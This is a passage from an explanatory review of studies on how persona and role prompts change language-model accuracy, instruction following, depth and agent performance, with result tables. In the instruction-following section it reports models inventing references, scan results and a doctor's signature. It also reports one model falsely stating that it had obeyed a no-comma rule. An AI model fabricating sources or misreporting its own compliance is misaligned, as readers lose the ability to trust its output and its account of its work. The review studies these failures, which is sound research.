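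The roles also described the task. In Object Tracking, the model was a recorder who "will fully record the whole process", which is close to telling it to write down every swap. In Last Letter, the teacher's description explained the puzzle. Accuracy on Last Letter was 60.8% with the description alone, 69.4 to 75.6% when a generic polite reply followed it, and 84.2% when the reply restated the puzzle. Kong and colleagues attribute the improvement to deeper immersion in the role, because longer generic replies did not do as well, but restating the task could have caused the same improvement.

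### Personas that lower the score

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found large drops in performance on the same version of GPT-3.5 when the model had personas with no bearing on the task. The researchers tested 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics on 24 datasets, 22 of them from MMLU, and told the model to show its work. Their persona instructions were stronger than a line such as "Your name is Maria". One of the three versions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona".

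The control used the same instructions with "a human" as the persona. Its results did not differ significantly from those with no persona, so the instructions did no harm by themselves. But "a physically-disabled person" and "a religious person" scored more than 35% below the human control on average. These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 39% would count as 35%. The largest loss on a single dataset was 69%, for the religious persona in college chemistry.

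Refusals account for part of this. The model replied, for example, that as a religious person it lacked the expertise to answer a physics question. Such replies made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona but less than 11% for the personas based on race, gender or politics. Wrong answers with plausible working also increased, and these are much harder to find than refusals, which a developer could find by searching an agent's log. On college mathematics questions that the model answered in both roles, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

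Gupta and colleagues also report that 80% of personas scored significantly lower on at least one dataset with their main model, and 42% did with GPT-4-Turbo, the least affected of the four models they tried. A harmless persona could easily meet this criterion by chance. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss, the chance of at least one across 24 independent datasets is 46%. The GPT-4-Turbo figure is therefore weak evidence of harm. But chance can't explain the GPT-3.5 results for the disabled, religious and atheist personas, which had significant losses on at least 20 of the 24 datasets.

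Telling the model not to refuse or stereotype, or telling it to treat the persona as competent as any human, had little effect. Adding a relevant profession, as in "a physically disabled historian", reduced the losses considerably, but the developer must know the subject of each question in advance.

### Counting the answers that a persona fixes and breaks

An average score doesn't show how many answers a persona changes. If a persona corrects 40 answers and spoils 35, the score hardly moves, even though 75 answers changed. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, therefore compared answers question by question. A model named an occupation suited to each question, then answered both with the prompt "You are a [occupation]" and without a persona.

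The first four columns of figures below are their results, as percentages of all questions. The last three follow from them.

| Dataset | Wrong both ways | Persona fixed | Persona broke | Right both ways | Accuracy without persona | Accuracy with persona | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 33.07 | 15.75 | 13.78 | 37.40 | 51.18 | 53.15 | 66.93 |
| Coin Flip | 4.60 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 73.40 | 91.40 | 77.40 | 95.40 |
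| StrategyQA | 19.39 | 12.31 | 10.31 | 57.99 | 68.30 | 70.30 | 80.61 |
| Object Tracking | 46.67 | 18.13 | 12.93 | 22.27 | 35.20 | 40.40 | 53.33 |

Accuracy with the persona is the share of questions answered correctly only with it plus the share answered correctly both with and without it. For AQuA, that is 15.75 + 37.40 = 53.15%. Accuracy without the persona is the share answered correctly only without it plus the share answered correctly both ways, or 13.78 + 37.40 = 51.18%. The ceiling is the score from always picking the correct answer when either answer is correct, so only questions answered wrong both ways lower it.

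On AQuA's 254 questions, the persona fixed 40 wrong answers and broke 35 right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 500 Coin Flip questions, it fixed 20 and broke 90, a difference far too large to be chance. Significance tests on paired answers use the number fixed and the number broken.

The Coin Flip result is hard to interpret, though, because Kim and colleagues don't name the model that produced it, and the figures don't match any of the three models in their main results. In those results, a persona raised Coin Flip accuracy by 9.0 points on GPT-4 and 11.7 on GPT-3.5, and lowered it by 0.5 on Llama 3.

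The ceilings are also weaker evidence about personas than they seem, because part of the gain comes from choosing in hindsight, as it did when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question. Comparing two prompts without personas would show how much of the gap between 53% and 67% on AQuA is due to the persona.

### Why GPT-4 improved so much

Over all twelve datasets, the same ones Kong and colleagues used, the three models responded very differently. The last column shows Jekyll & Hyde, Kim and colleagues' method for combining answers with and without a persona.

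| Model | Average without persona (%) | Average with persona (%) | Datasets where the persona lost | Average with Jekyll & Hyde (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 84.7 | 4 of 12 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 2 of 12 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 78.1 | 78.4 | 7 of 12 | 80.3 |

Llama 3 lost accuracy on seven datasets, but no loss exceeded three points, and gains elsewhere slightly outweighed the losses. GPT-4's average rose by 8.5 points. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from Last Letter, where accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.8%, and most of the rest came from Coin Flip and Object Tracking. On the other nine datasets, GPT-4's average rose by 0.8 points, almost entirely because of AQuA.

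GPT-4 most likely improved because the persona made it answer at greater length, whereas without one it gave the combined letters at once. The occupation itself is very unlikely to have made GPT-4 several times better at finding the last letter of a word. Llama 3, a much weaker model on arithmetic, scored 86.4% on the same puzzle without a persona, most likely because it wrote out its steps by default. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often each model wrote steps or try "Let's think step by step" on GPT-4, so they can't confirm this explanation.

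Later results with Kong and colleagues' role prompts support the explanation. In *Persona Switch*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) tested the prompts on five of the datasets with three small open-weight models. The prompts lowered average accuracy on all three models, by 2.2 to 5.1 points. In the paper's printed example from Last Letter, Llama 3.1 8B wrote out the steps without a role, and adding the role lowered its score on that dataset from 82.8% to 74.2%. The Object Tracking role, which is the one that tells the model to record the whole process, raised the same model's score from 58.8% to 71.3%.

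Anyone using GPT-4 still benefits from the improvement. A model builds on what it has already written, so written steps let it solve problems it can't solve in one go. But a developer can get the model to write out steps without a persona. In a small test by Kim and colleagues with GPT-3.5 on AQuA, a prompt with "You are a" plus an occupation scored 65.75%, one question more than the 65.35% for a plain instruction to solve the maths question correctly. Combining the two lowered the score to 62.99%.

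### Jekyll & Hyde

Since a persona fixes some answers and breaks others, Kim and colleagues tried to keep only the good changes. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and names a job that would suit it.
2. The model solves the question twice, once with that job as its persona and once without a persona.
3. A judge, which is the same model with a different prompt, solves the question itself and decides which of the two solutions is better. It does this twice, with the solutions in opposite orders.
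4. If the two verdicts agree, the preferred solution becomes the answer. If they differ, the judge tries again, up to a limit of five attempts. After that the method returns "Can't answer".

Swapping the order of the solutions guards against position bias, a judging model's tendency to favour a solution because of where it appears. Letting the model name the job also gave steadier results than choosing one by hand. With Llama 3 on AQuA, the roles of maths teacher, mathematician and maths tutor gave scores with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 for generated jobs. There were only three runs of each, and the averages were about the same.

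The abstract of the published version, *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025), reports an average gain of 9.98 points on GPT-4. That gain is measured against using no persona, so it includes the jump on Last Letter. Compared with using the persona alone, Jekyll & Hyde gained 1.5 points on GPT-4, 1.7 on GPT-3.5 and 1.9 on Llama 3.

A full pass takes at least five calls to the model: one to name the job, two to solve the question and two to judge. Kim and colleagues report averages of 3.8 to 5.0 calls, which suggests they skipped the judge when both solutions gave the same answer. A simpler way to use those calls is majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the number of calls per question in brackets.

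| Model and dataset | Voting, no persona | Voting, persona | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AQuA | 70.9 (4) | 73.2 (6) | 76.9 (3.8) |
| GPT-4, Object Tracking | 46.0 (5) | 59.2 (6) | 61.7 (4.1) |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 66.1 (5) | 66.5 (6) | 68.0 (4.4) |
| GPT-3.5, Object Tracking | 34.0 (5) | 33.7 (6) | 42.2 (4.3) |
| Llama 3, AQuA | 60.6 (5) | 59.1 (6) | 54.1 (5.0) |
| Llama 3, Object Tracking | 49.9 (5) | 47.1 (6) | 48.6 (4.6) |

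Jekyll & Hyde did best on the two OpenAI models. On Llama 3, ordinary voting without a persona beat it on both datasets, by 6.6 points on AQuA. The paper leaves Llama 3 out of its main comparison and reports these results only in an appendix. Voting with a persona was also at a disadvantage, because it used three of its six calls to name jobs and only the other three produced votes.

It's unclear whether the method works because of the persona. The judge solves every question it receives, which adds a third attempt, and it might do as well with two solutions written without a persona. Kim and colleagues didn't test that combination.

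*Persona Switch* raises the same doubt. The model writes each step of its reasoning both with and without a role, then keeps the version in which it was more confident, measured by the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 74.5%, compared with 69.7% without a role and 67.6% with one. But picking between the two versions at random scored 71.5%, also better than either prompt alone. Writing the answer in separate steps, or mixing two prompts of any kind, may account for part of the gain.

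### Twenty models and the problem of picking the best role

The largest recent test is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues told each model that it was an expert in some field and should "think step-by-step before answering". They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and report that this combination beat both a plain prompt and "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of cases, with gains of up to 44 points.

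These figures make the roles look better than they are. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues picked the combination of role and prompt position that scored best on the test questions, and their main results show only that combination. They tried 24 combinations (eight roles in three positions) on three of the OpenAI models and six on most of the open-weight models.

As a rough calculation for AQuA, suppose 24 prompts are equally good and, for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 15% of questions. With 254 questions, the highest-scoring prompt will score about three points above its true accuracy by luck. Luck could therefore explain the reported gains of 1.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.0 for GPT-4.1-nano, but GPT-4o-mini's 9.5-point gain is too large to explain this way.

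In a second version of the experiment, each model named its own role, which left only three positions to choose from. The number of models that beat both baselines on AQuA fell from 15 to 9. The self-chosen roles may have been worse, but having fewer options would also lower the number, because each model had fewer chances to beat the baselines by luck.

To save money, Khan and colleagues chose the roles for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by testing all eight on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This could understate the benefit, because the small model's best role may not suit a larger one. It could also overstate the benefit, because the test questions were the same and a role that happened to suit them could keep some of its advantage. This method probably inflates the results less than choosing a role on the model under test, although the larger models still got the best of three positions. The larger models'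 gains were mostly tiny, with a median difference from the better baseline of 0.15 points across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Nine pairs improved and five got worse.

The 44-point gain has a different problem, which is that Khan and colleagues' software probably misread many of Gemma3-12b's answers. It searched each response for the first token that looked like an answer. Gemma scored 23.2% on AQuA with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3% with a role. AQuA questions have five options, so 23% is close to guessing, yet the same model solved about 86% of the school maths questions in GSM8K without a role. On the algebra questions in another benchmark, MATH, where the prompts specified the answer format, Gemma scored 86.1% with a plain prompt and 86.6% with a role.

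The roles did badly on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions. Even with the best variant, 14 of the 20 models scored below the better baseline. Khan and colleagues blame the request for step-by-step reasoning, which also lowered many scores when the prompt included no role.

They conclude that the role has to match the task, because poets, comedians and politicians usually did worse than experts. On AQuA, however, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher as a politician (79.5%) than with its best expert role (78.7%). As a poet it scored 20.1%, which is again what guessing would produce. That score may reflect the form of its answers more than its mathematical ability.

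### Training on answers that a program can check

Khan and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before every answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The reward does not depend on style, so a model might learn to solve the problem in much the same way whatever persona its prompt describes.

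*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 16 personas, including scientific experts, people with different levels of education and various job roles. Its persona stability score is the accuracy with the worst persona divided by the accuracy with the best, so a score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. Qwen3 models, which developers trained with RLVR or on the output of models trained that way, had higher scores on two mathematics benchmarks than Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. But these families differ in many other ways. The ratio also favours accurate models, because a five-point loss gives 0.95 if the best accuracy is 95%, but 0.83 if it is 30%.

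To isolate the effect of training, Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school maths problems in different ways. Their own variant, PerMix-RLVR, puts a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt of each training problem. None of the training personas appeared in the tests. These are the results on MATH500, a harder set of problems not used in training.

| Training | Worst persona (%) | Best persona (%) | Mean (%) | Stability |
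|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 0.619 |
| Imitating written solutions | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 0.805 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 0.675 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 0.818 |

Ordinary RLVR made the model more accurate but only slightly more stable. The gap between the best and worst personas shrank from 17.4 points to 15.6, and on easy programming problems stability fell from 0.741 to 0.721. Training the model to imitate written solutions made it much more stable than RLVR did, but it performed worse with almost every persona. PerMix-RLVR more than halved the gap without lowering average accuracy, so training with varied personas seems to matter more for stability than the checkable reward alone.

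Oh and colleagues' theory suggests why. Let *μ* be the chance that the original model answers correctly with a given persona. If training includes personas and reaches its optimum, the new chance of a correct answer is:

*A* = *kμ* / (*kμ* + 1 − *μ*)

In effect, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *k* for every persona, where *k* is greater than 1 and is larger when training lets the model move further from its original behaviour. If *k* is 9, a persona with an 80% chance of success rises to 97% and one with a 40% chance rises to 86%. The worse persona gains more, and stability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the model never succeeds with a persona, its success rate with that persona stays at zero. Ordinary RLVR trains only on the model's default style, so the formula doesn't guarantee the same benefit when a persona changes that style.

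Greater stability may also make a model less likely to play a part. Oh and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Qwen3-32B to solve problems as a kindergartener, and had another model judge which sounded more like one. The judge preferred Llama in 50% of comparisons and Qwen3 in 33%, with the rest tied. In the controlled experiment, ordinary RLVR lowered the score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06, while PerMix-RLVR raised it to 3.41. Feng, Dou and Kong tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* and likewise found that a chain of thought can make role-play worse.

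Personas still affect some models trained for reasoning. In the PRISM experiments, the reasoning-distilled models scored higher on some tasks with almost any persona. But a model that already writes out its working has less to gain from a role that prompts it to do so. If a database agent merges records without comparing them properly, a developer should tell it to list the matching and conflicting fields before each merge.

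## Using a role to set depth, style and format

Many tasks people give a model, such as writing a clinical guideline, project plan or code review, have no single right answer, and the result can be thorough but hard to read, or the reverse. Naming a profession usually makes such work more detailed and more professional in tone, but it can also make models much worse at following explicit instructions about wording and length. Hu and colleagues found gains in writing and extraction, but they tested very few questions. Two larger studies from 2026 examine this kind of work in more detail.

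### One request, with and without a role

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), draws on logs of real chatbot conversations in which the user gave the model a role and then a substantial task. Ji and colleagues wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. In one pair, the user asks for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and the second version adds only the words "as a data scientist". The role is therefore in the user's message, not in a system prompt.

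Both versions ended with the same one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a fixed number of sentences, a forbidden word or no commas. Eight models answered about 1,340 pairs each. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then played the user and kept most conversations going for three to five turns.

Four of the study's measures matter most here. Expert depth is whether an answer sets sensible priorities, recognises trade-offs and unusual cases, and uses specialist concepts properly. Procedural completeness ("procedural fidelity" in the paper) is whether the result is a usable document with all its necessary parts rather than an outline. Non-fabrication is whether the answer avoids statistics, citations, named institutions and other concrete details that nothing in the conversation supports. Nobody checked these details against outside sources, so a true statistic could count against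 an answer. Instruction following is the share of prompts on which the model met every added constraint.

A program scored instruction following. For the other three measures, a model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions per task, working from the version without the role. A judge, again Qwen3.5-397B, then applied the same questions to both answers. The share of questions passed becomes a score from 1 to 5:

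score = 1 + 4 × share passed

Ji and colleagues convert changes in this score to percentage points by dividing them by 5. Because the scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of only 4, this slightly understates the changes. Qwen3.5-4B's depth score rose from 2.56 to 3.55, which they report as 19.8 points, but the share of questions passed rose by about 25 points.

### Deeper answers that break more rules

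The middle three columns show the change the paper reports in each score, in percentage points, when the request included a role. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, first without the role and then with it.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Non-fabrication | Every constraint met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 | 76.9 → 52.4 |
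| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 | 80.3 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 | 80.3 → 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 | 84.5 → 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 | 78.4 → 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 | 74.9 → 58.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 | 89.4 → 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.84 | 89.0 → 58.9 |

The role clearly improved depth in six of the eight models. Llama's gain was not statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and wrote less complete documents. Instruction following fell by 17 to 30 points in every model, so Sonnet became much worse at following instructions and did not improve on any of these measures.

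Adding the role to the sepsis request raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2. The model had described a generic prediction pipeline without the role. With it, the model chose a technique suited to data in which few patients have sepsis and warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. That warning concerns medicine rather than data science, so the role seems to have prompted a more thorough answer in general.

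Deeper answers were not reliably more correct. The Qwen judge rated domain claims as more accurate with a role for most models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated a sample of the same answers as slightly less accurate with a role. This fits the research on factual questions, in which expert personas rarely made models more accurate.

Some of the added depth comes from longer answers. In the Qwen models, the gain in depth was 0.97 on the five-point scale over all pairs, but 0.46 among pairs of similar length. The gain in completeness fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The extra length isn't necessarily padding, because a complete plan needs more words than an outline. But a developer might get part of the same benefit by asking for a longer answer.

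A role reduced the odds of meeting a given constraint by about 88%. The length of the first answer explains almost none of this drop, since adjusting for it barely changed the figure. Compliance fell most for constraints on the text itself, such as required or forbidden words, length limits and a fixed closing phrase, and less for constraints on the outer structure, such as titles and section labels.

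In one pair of responses, the user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and complied with the ban. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a usage note and examples, which together contained four commas. In the note, it said that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed. The model had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the explanation that the role seems to have prompted.

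### The cardiologist's guideline

Ji and colleagues open their paper with an example in which both kinds of reliability decline. The task was to write a brief emergency-department guideline for adults with acute decompensated heart failure, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The answer had to begin with a title in double angle brackets and contain no commas.

The answer without a role met both constraints and scored 5.0 for general reliability, but its advice was generic, such as monitoring kidney function. Given the role of cardiologist, the model used more specialist terms but failed the constraint check and included a reference that Ji and colleagues mark as fabricated. Its general reliability score fell to 3.4, equivalent to passing 60% of the checklist. The cardiologist answer would be worse for a hospital, because a doctor can easily see that a draft is too generic but might not notice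 a false reference.

The example is much more extreme than the averages, though. The largest average fall in non-fabrication in any model was 0.12 on the same five-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the general score in this example.

### Do roles make models invent more?

According to the paper's abstract, persona conditioning "increases unsupported real-world specificity through persona-induced elaboration". The measured changes, which range from −2.45 to +0.91 points, are smaller and less consistent than this suggests. Five models got significantly worse, GPT-5.4 got significantly better, and the two largest Qwen models showed no significant change.

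In the Qwen family, the decline disappeared after adjusting for answer length. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the role acts partly through length, because it leads the model to write more, and longer answers have more room for unsupported details. That is reasonable, since a reader receives the whole answer. It also means that a length limit might remove much of the problem, if the model obeys it.

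Some stronger evidence supports their wording. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it preferred the one with the role on this measure only 22 to 36% of the time for each of the six models compared this way. Those six did not include GPT-5.4, the only model that clearly improved.

Refusals also complicate the measure. One user asked for a long, detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused and scored 5.0 for non-fabrication and 1.0 for depth. With the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study and made up scan results, a journal article and a doctor's signature, scoring 2.6 for non-fabrication and 5.0 for depth. The role plainly contributed to the fabrications, but any model that agreed to write this document would have had to make something up.

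In the four Qwen models, the non-fabrication score also fell by 7 to 8 points from the first turn to the second, far more than a role changed it in any model. Ji and colleagues scored each turn together with everything before it, so an unsupported figure in the first answer still counted against later ones. A developer can reduce this risk by checking the first answer before the model builds on it.

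### How far to trust the trade-off

Qwen3.5-397B was the judge, the simulated user and one of the models under test, so it could have favoured its own answers. Ji and colleagues therefore had three models from other companies score 200 of its pairs. All three gave higher completeness scores to answers written with a role, by 0.52 to 0.63 on the five-point scale. The gain in depth was 0.37 in Gemini's scores and only 0.05 in Claude Opus's. Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which answer had the role, and they agreed with the Qwen judge about as often as with each other.

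The size of the gain in depth is less certain. On the 200 pairs, the Qwen judge's scores showed a gain of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the same model in the full study. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the sample or the scoring method must have differed.

The instruction-following scores did not depend on a judge, but the added constraints may exaggerate the loss. Ji and colleagues removed constraints that clashed with a task, but a constraint can suit the task and still clash with the way a profession writes. Cardiologists use commas in guidelines, for example, and analysts normally explain their work, so a constraint that forbids either conflicts with the role. The scores give some support to this explanation. Without a role, the models met every constraint on 75 to 89% of prompts. With one, all eight scored between 52 and 60%, as if a fixed share of prompts had become very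 hard for any model. A developer who asks for a title and labelled sections will probably lose less than these averages suggest, but word limits and forbidden terms, which are common in real work, were among the worst affected constraints.

After the first turn, the two conversations in a pair can diverge because the simulated user replies to different answers, so a difference in later turns may come from a different question. The simulated user's instructions also included a persona field and were the same in both conditions, so some roles may have appeared in conversations that were supposed to have none. This matters little for instruction following, which Ji and colleagues seem to have measured only on the first answer.

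An independent study found a loss in the same direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire. They tested the models on IFBench, a set of prompts with checkable constraints such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The models generally met fewer constraints in character than without a persona. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fictional characters are a harder test than professions because the model has to keep up an unusual voice while meeting the constraints.

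The same experiment is a reason not to rely on a role to set the style of a long conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues continued the dialogues for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's voice and returned to their normal behaviour, and did so faster when the user asked for practical help than when the conversation was about the character. A tutor whose role is to ask questions could start giving answers.

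### Four ways to choose an expert

If a role changes the depth of an answer, a better-chosen role might help more. Xiao and colleagues compared four options on their 1,140 open-ended questions: no role, a one-line generic expert, and two ways of picking from a library of 38 expert prompts. The first way compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to pick the prompt closest in meaning to the question. The second, a hybrid, uses embeddings to make a shortlist and has a language model choose from it. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

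| Choice of role | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Accuracy | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Closest in meaning | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Hybrid | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

Every kind of role increased depth and reduced clarity, so the averages hardly differ. The two library methods raised safety but slightly lowered accuracy, and the generic expert line lowered safety. The generic expert line provided about two-thirds of the hybrid method's gain in depth with about half its loss in clarity, and it needed no library or extra model call.

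Xiao and colleagues wrote the library's prompts to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology as well as to name a job, so some of the lost clarity came from following the prompts. A prompt that names the same profession and tells the model to use plain language might do better on both measures, but they didn't test one.

Roles helped most when the user wanted advice. On 850 advisory questions, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, answers averaged 4.403 with the hybrid method and 4.376 without a role. On 284 conceptual questions, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, answers without a role scored higher, at 4.435 against 4.319. Caution and structure are useful in medical advice but can get in the way of a simple explanation. The gain on advisory questions is tiny, about a quarter of the loss on conceptual ones, and comes from one older model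 and one judge, with no check by people.

### Naming a profession or asking directly

A developer who wants an in-depth answer, written for a particular reader or in a fixed format, can either state these requirements or name a profession and hope that the model infers them. No study seems to have directly compared the two approaches.

The nearest comparison between a role and plain instructions comes from one of the 12 studies reviewed in *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026). That study compared a simple role prompt with a longer prompt that set out counselling steps, therapeutic frameworks and ethical guidelines. The longer prompt produced better responses, but it also defined a counsellor role and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the plain instructions. Three other studies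 in the review varied the role alone. In one, writing the prompt as a health professional usually brought answers closer to clinical guidelines, but on nutrition, prompts written in a patient's style did better.

*From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) compares the effects of removing the role and the format instruction from prompts that a program had optimised for five datasets. Removing the role lowered the score by 0.029 on average, and removing the format instruction lowered it by 0.035. The two parts look about equally useful, but the program had tuned the rest of the prompt with both in place. The result also may not apply to plans or guidelines, because the datasets include school maths and reading comprehension, which have right answers.

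Research suggests that direct requests work when they are specific. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) took 400 questions about eye conditions from YouTube comments and tried to match each answer's reading level to that of its question. When a program calculated the question's level and the prompt stated it, agreement reached 0.94 for Gemini 3 and 0.90 for GPT 5.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both models stayed more than 98% accurate. When the model had to infer the level from the question's wording, agreement was poor.

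A vague request is much less effective. *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials* tested six models on writing instructions for giving newborns oxygen at home. A prompt to simplify the text lowered its professional quality without making it easier to understand or act on.

Naming the reader has limits too. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, asked models for five versions of each of 98 scientific answers, for readers from a college student to a senior researcher. The versions nearly always got longer as the reader became more expert, but other changes were less reliable. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46% of the questions. That is still far better than chance, which would put five versions in the right order about once in 120 attempts.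 The models struggled most at the top of the range, where they had to distinguish a postdoctoral researcher from a senior one.

Developers who can describe a good answer should therefore do so in the prompt. Suppose the database agent writes a monthly report for the sales manager. The role "You are an expert database engineer" may well produce more detail, but in terms the manager doesn't understand. The prompt could instead say "Start with the problem that affects most customers, explain each one without database terms, say what you are unsure of, and stay under 300 words." These instructions cover depth, reader and format, and a program can check the word limit.

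Naming a profession is more useful when a person will read the result and the developer doesn't know the field well enough to list what an expert would include. The developer can also ask the model for that list, correct it with an expert's help, and put it in the prompt instead of the role. If a document needs both an expert's detail and a strict format, the developer can use the role in one call to draft it and leave the role out of a second call to reformat it. None of these studies tested this method, but it keeps the role out of the formatting step, where it seems to do the most harm. Someone still has to check the references in the draft.

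## Writing the role of a single tool-using agent

The most useful lines in an agent's role description limit its job and the form of its answers. In the best controlled test so far, such limits made a coding system much cheaper to run without clearly changing how many tasks it solved. There is no good evidence that giving an agent a name, an origin or a profession helps it. One study reports that they can do serious harm, but its design leaves the cause uncertain.

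### Why agents need their own evidence

An agent makes a series of choices, and each choice determines what it reads next. If the database agent searches by surname when it should search by address, it gets a different list of records, and every later decision depends on that list. A role that slightly changes the first search could therefore change the final result a great deal.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how small the first difference between two runs can be. They ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects. One task was to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs with identical settings began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent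 chose a file to search without checking that it was the right one, and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick the most probable token, did not remove the variation.

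Feedback from tools can also help an agent correct a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so recovery may not cause the whole difference.

However, agents often fail to use the feedback. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) presented two versions of a model with the same 191 failed tool calls. The base version corrected 27.2% of them in its next action, and the version with extra training on multi-step tasks corrected 41.4%. Past errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained more mistakes,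 and using larger models did not prevent this. A persona's effect on single answers is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on an agent.

### Twenty-three identities in five environments

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested whether irrelevant identities affect agents. Their 23 personas covered three genders, six races or places of origin, six religions and eight professions, from labourer to CEO. They ran the tests on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

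Each persona was a short conversation placed before the task. A user message began "From now on, you are a", followed by the role, and a prewritten reply offered to help with any questions. The baseline had neither message.

All five environments appear in *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of agent tests. In the household environment, the agent moves through a text simulation of a home and carries out requests such as putting a pan on the dining table. In the other four, it shops on a simulated website, plays a card game between two teams of fish, runs operating-system commands, or queries and changes databases.

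Cao and colleagues report that scores on the database and command tasks typically moved by 2 to 5 points. Scores on the card game varied far more. DeepSeek-V3's score fell 26.2 points, from 71.2 without a persona to 45.0 as someone "from Africa". They conclude that personas bring out stereotypes and interfere with the model's core reasoning.

They print full scores only for the race and origin personas. The table below condenses these scores, with each cell giving the baseline, then the average of the six personas, and the lowest and highest persona scores in brackets. The number of test tasks is the standard one in AgentBench.

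| Environment | Test tasks | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 78.2 → 67.4 (59.1–70.9) | 71.2 → 58.9 (45.0–77.0) | 61.7 → 48.1 (37.9–57.9) |
| Household | 50 | 52.0 → 51.3 (46.0–56.0) | 86.0 → 90.0 (86.0–92.0) | 72.0 → 72.7 (70.0–76.0) |
| Commands | 144 | 34.0 → 33.9 (31.9–38.2) | 31.9 → 34.8 (31.9–38.2) | 45.8 → 45.6 (43.1–49.3) |
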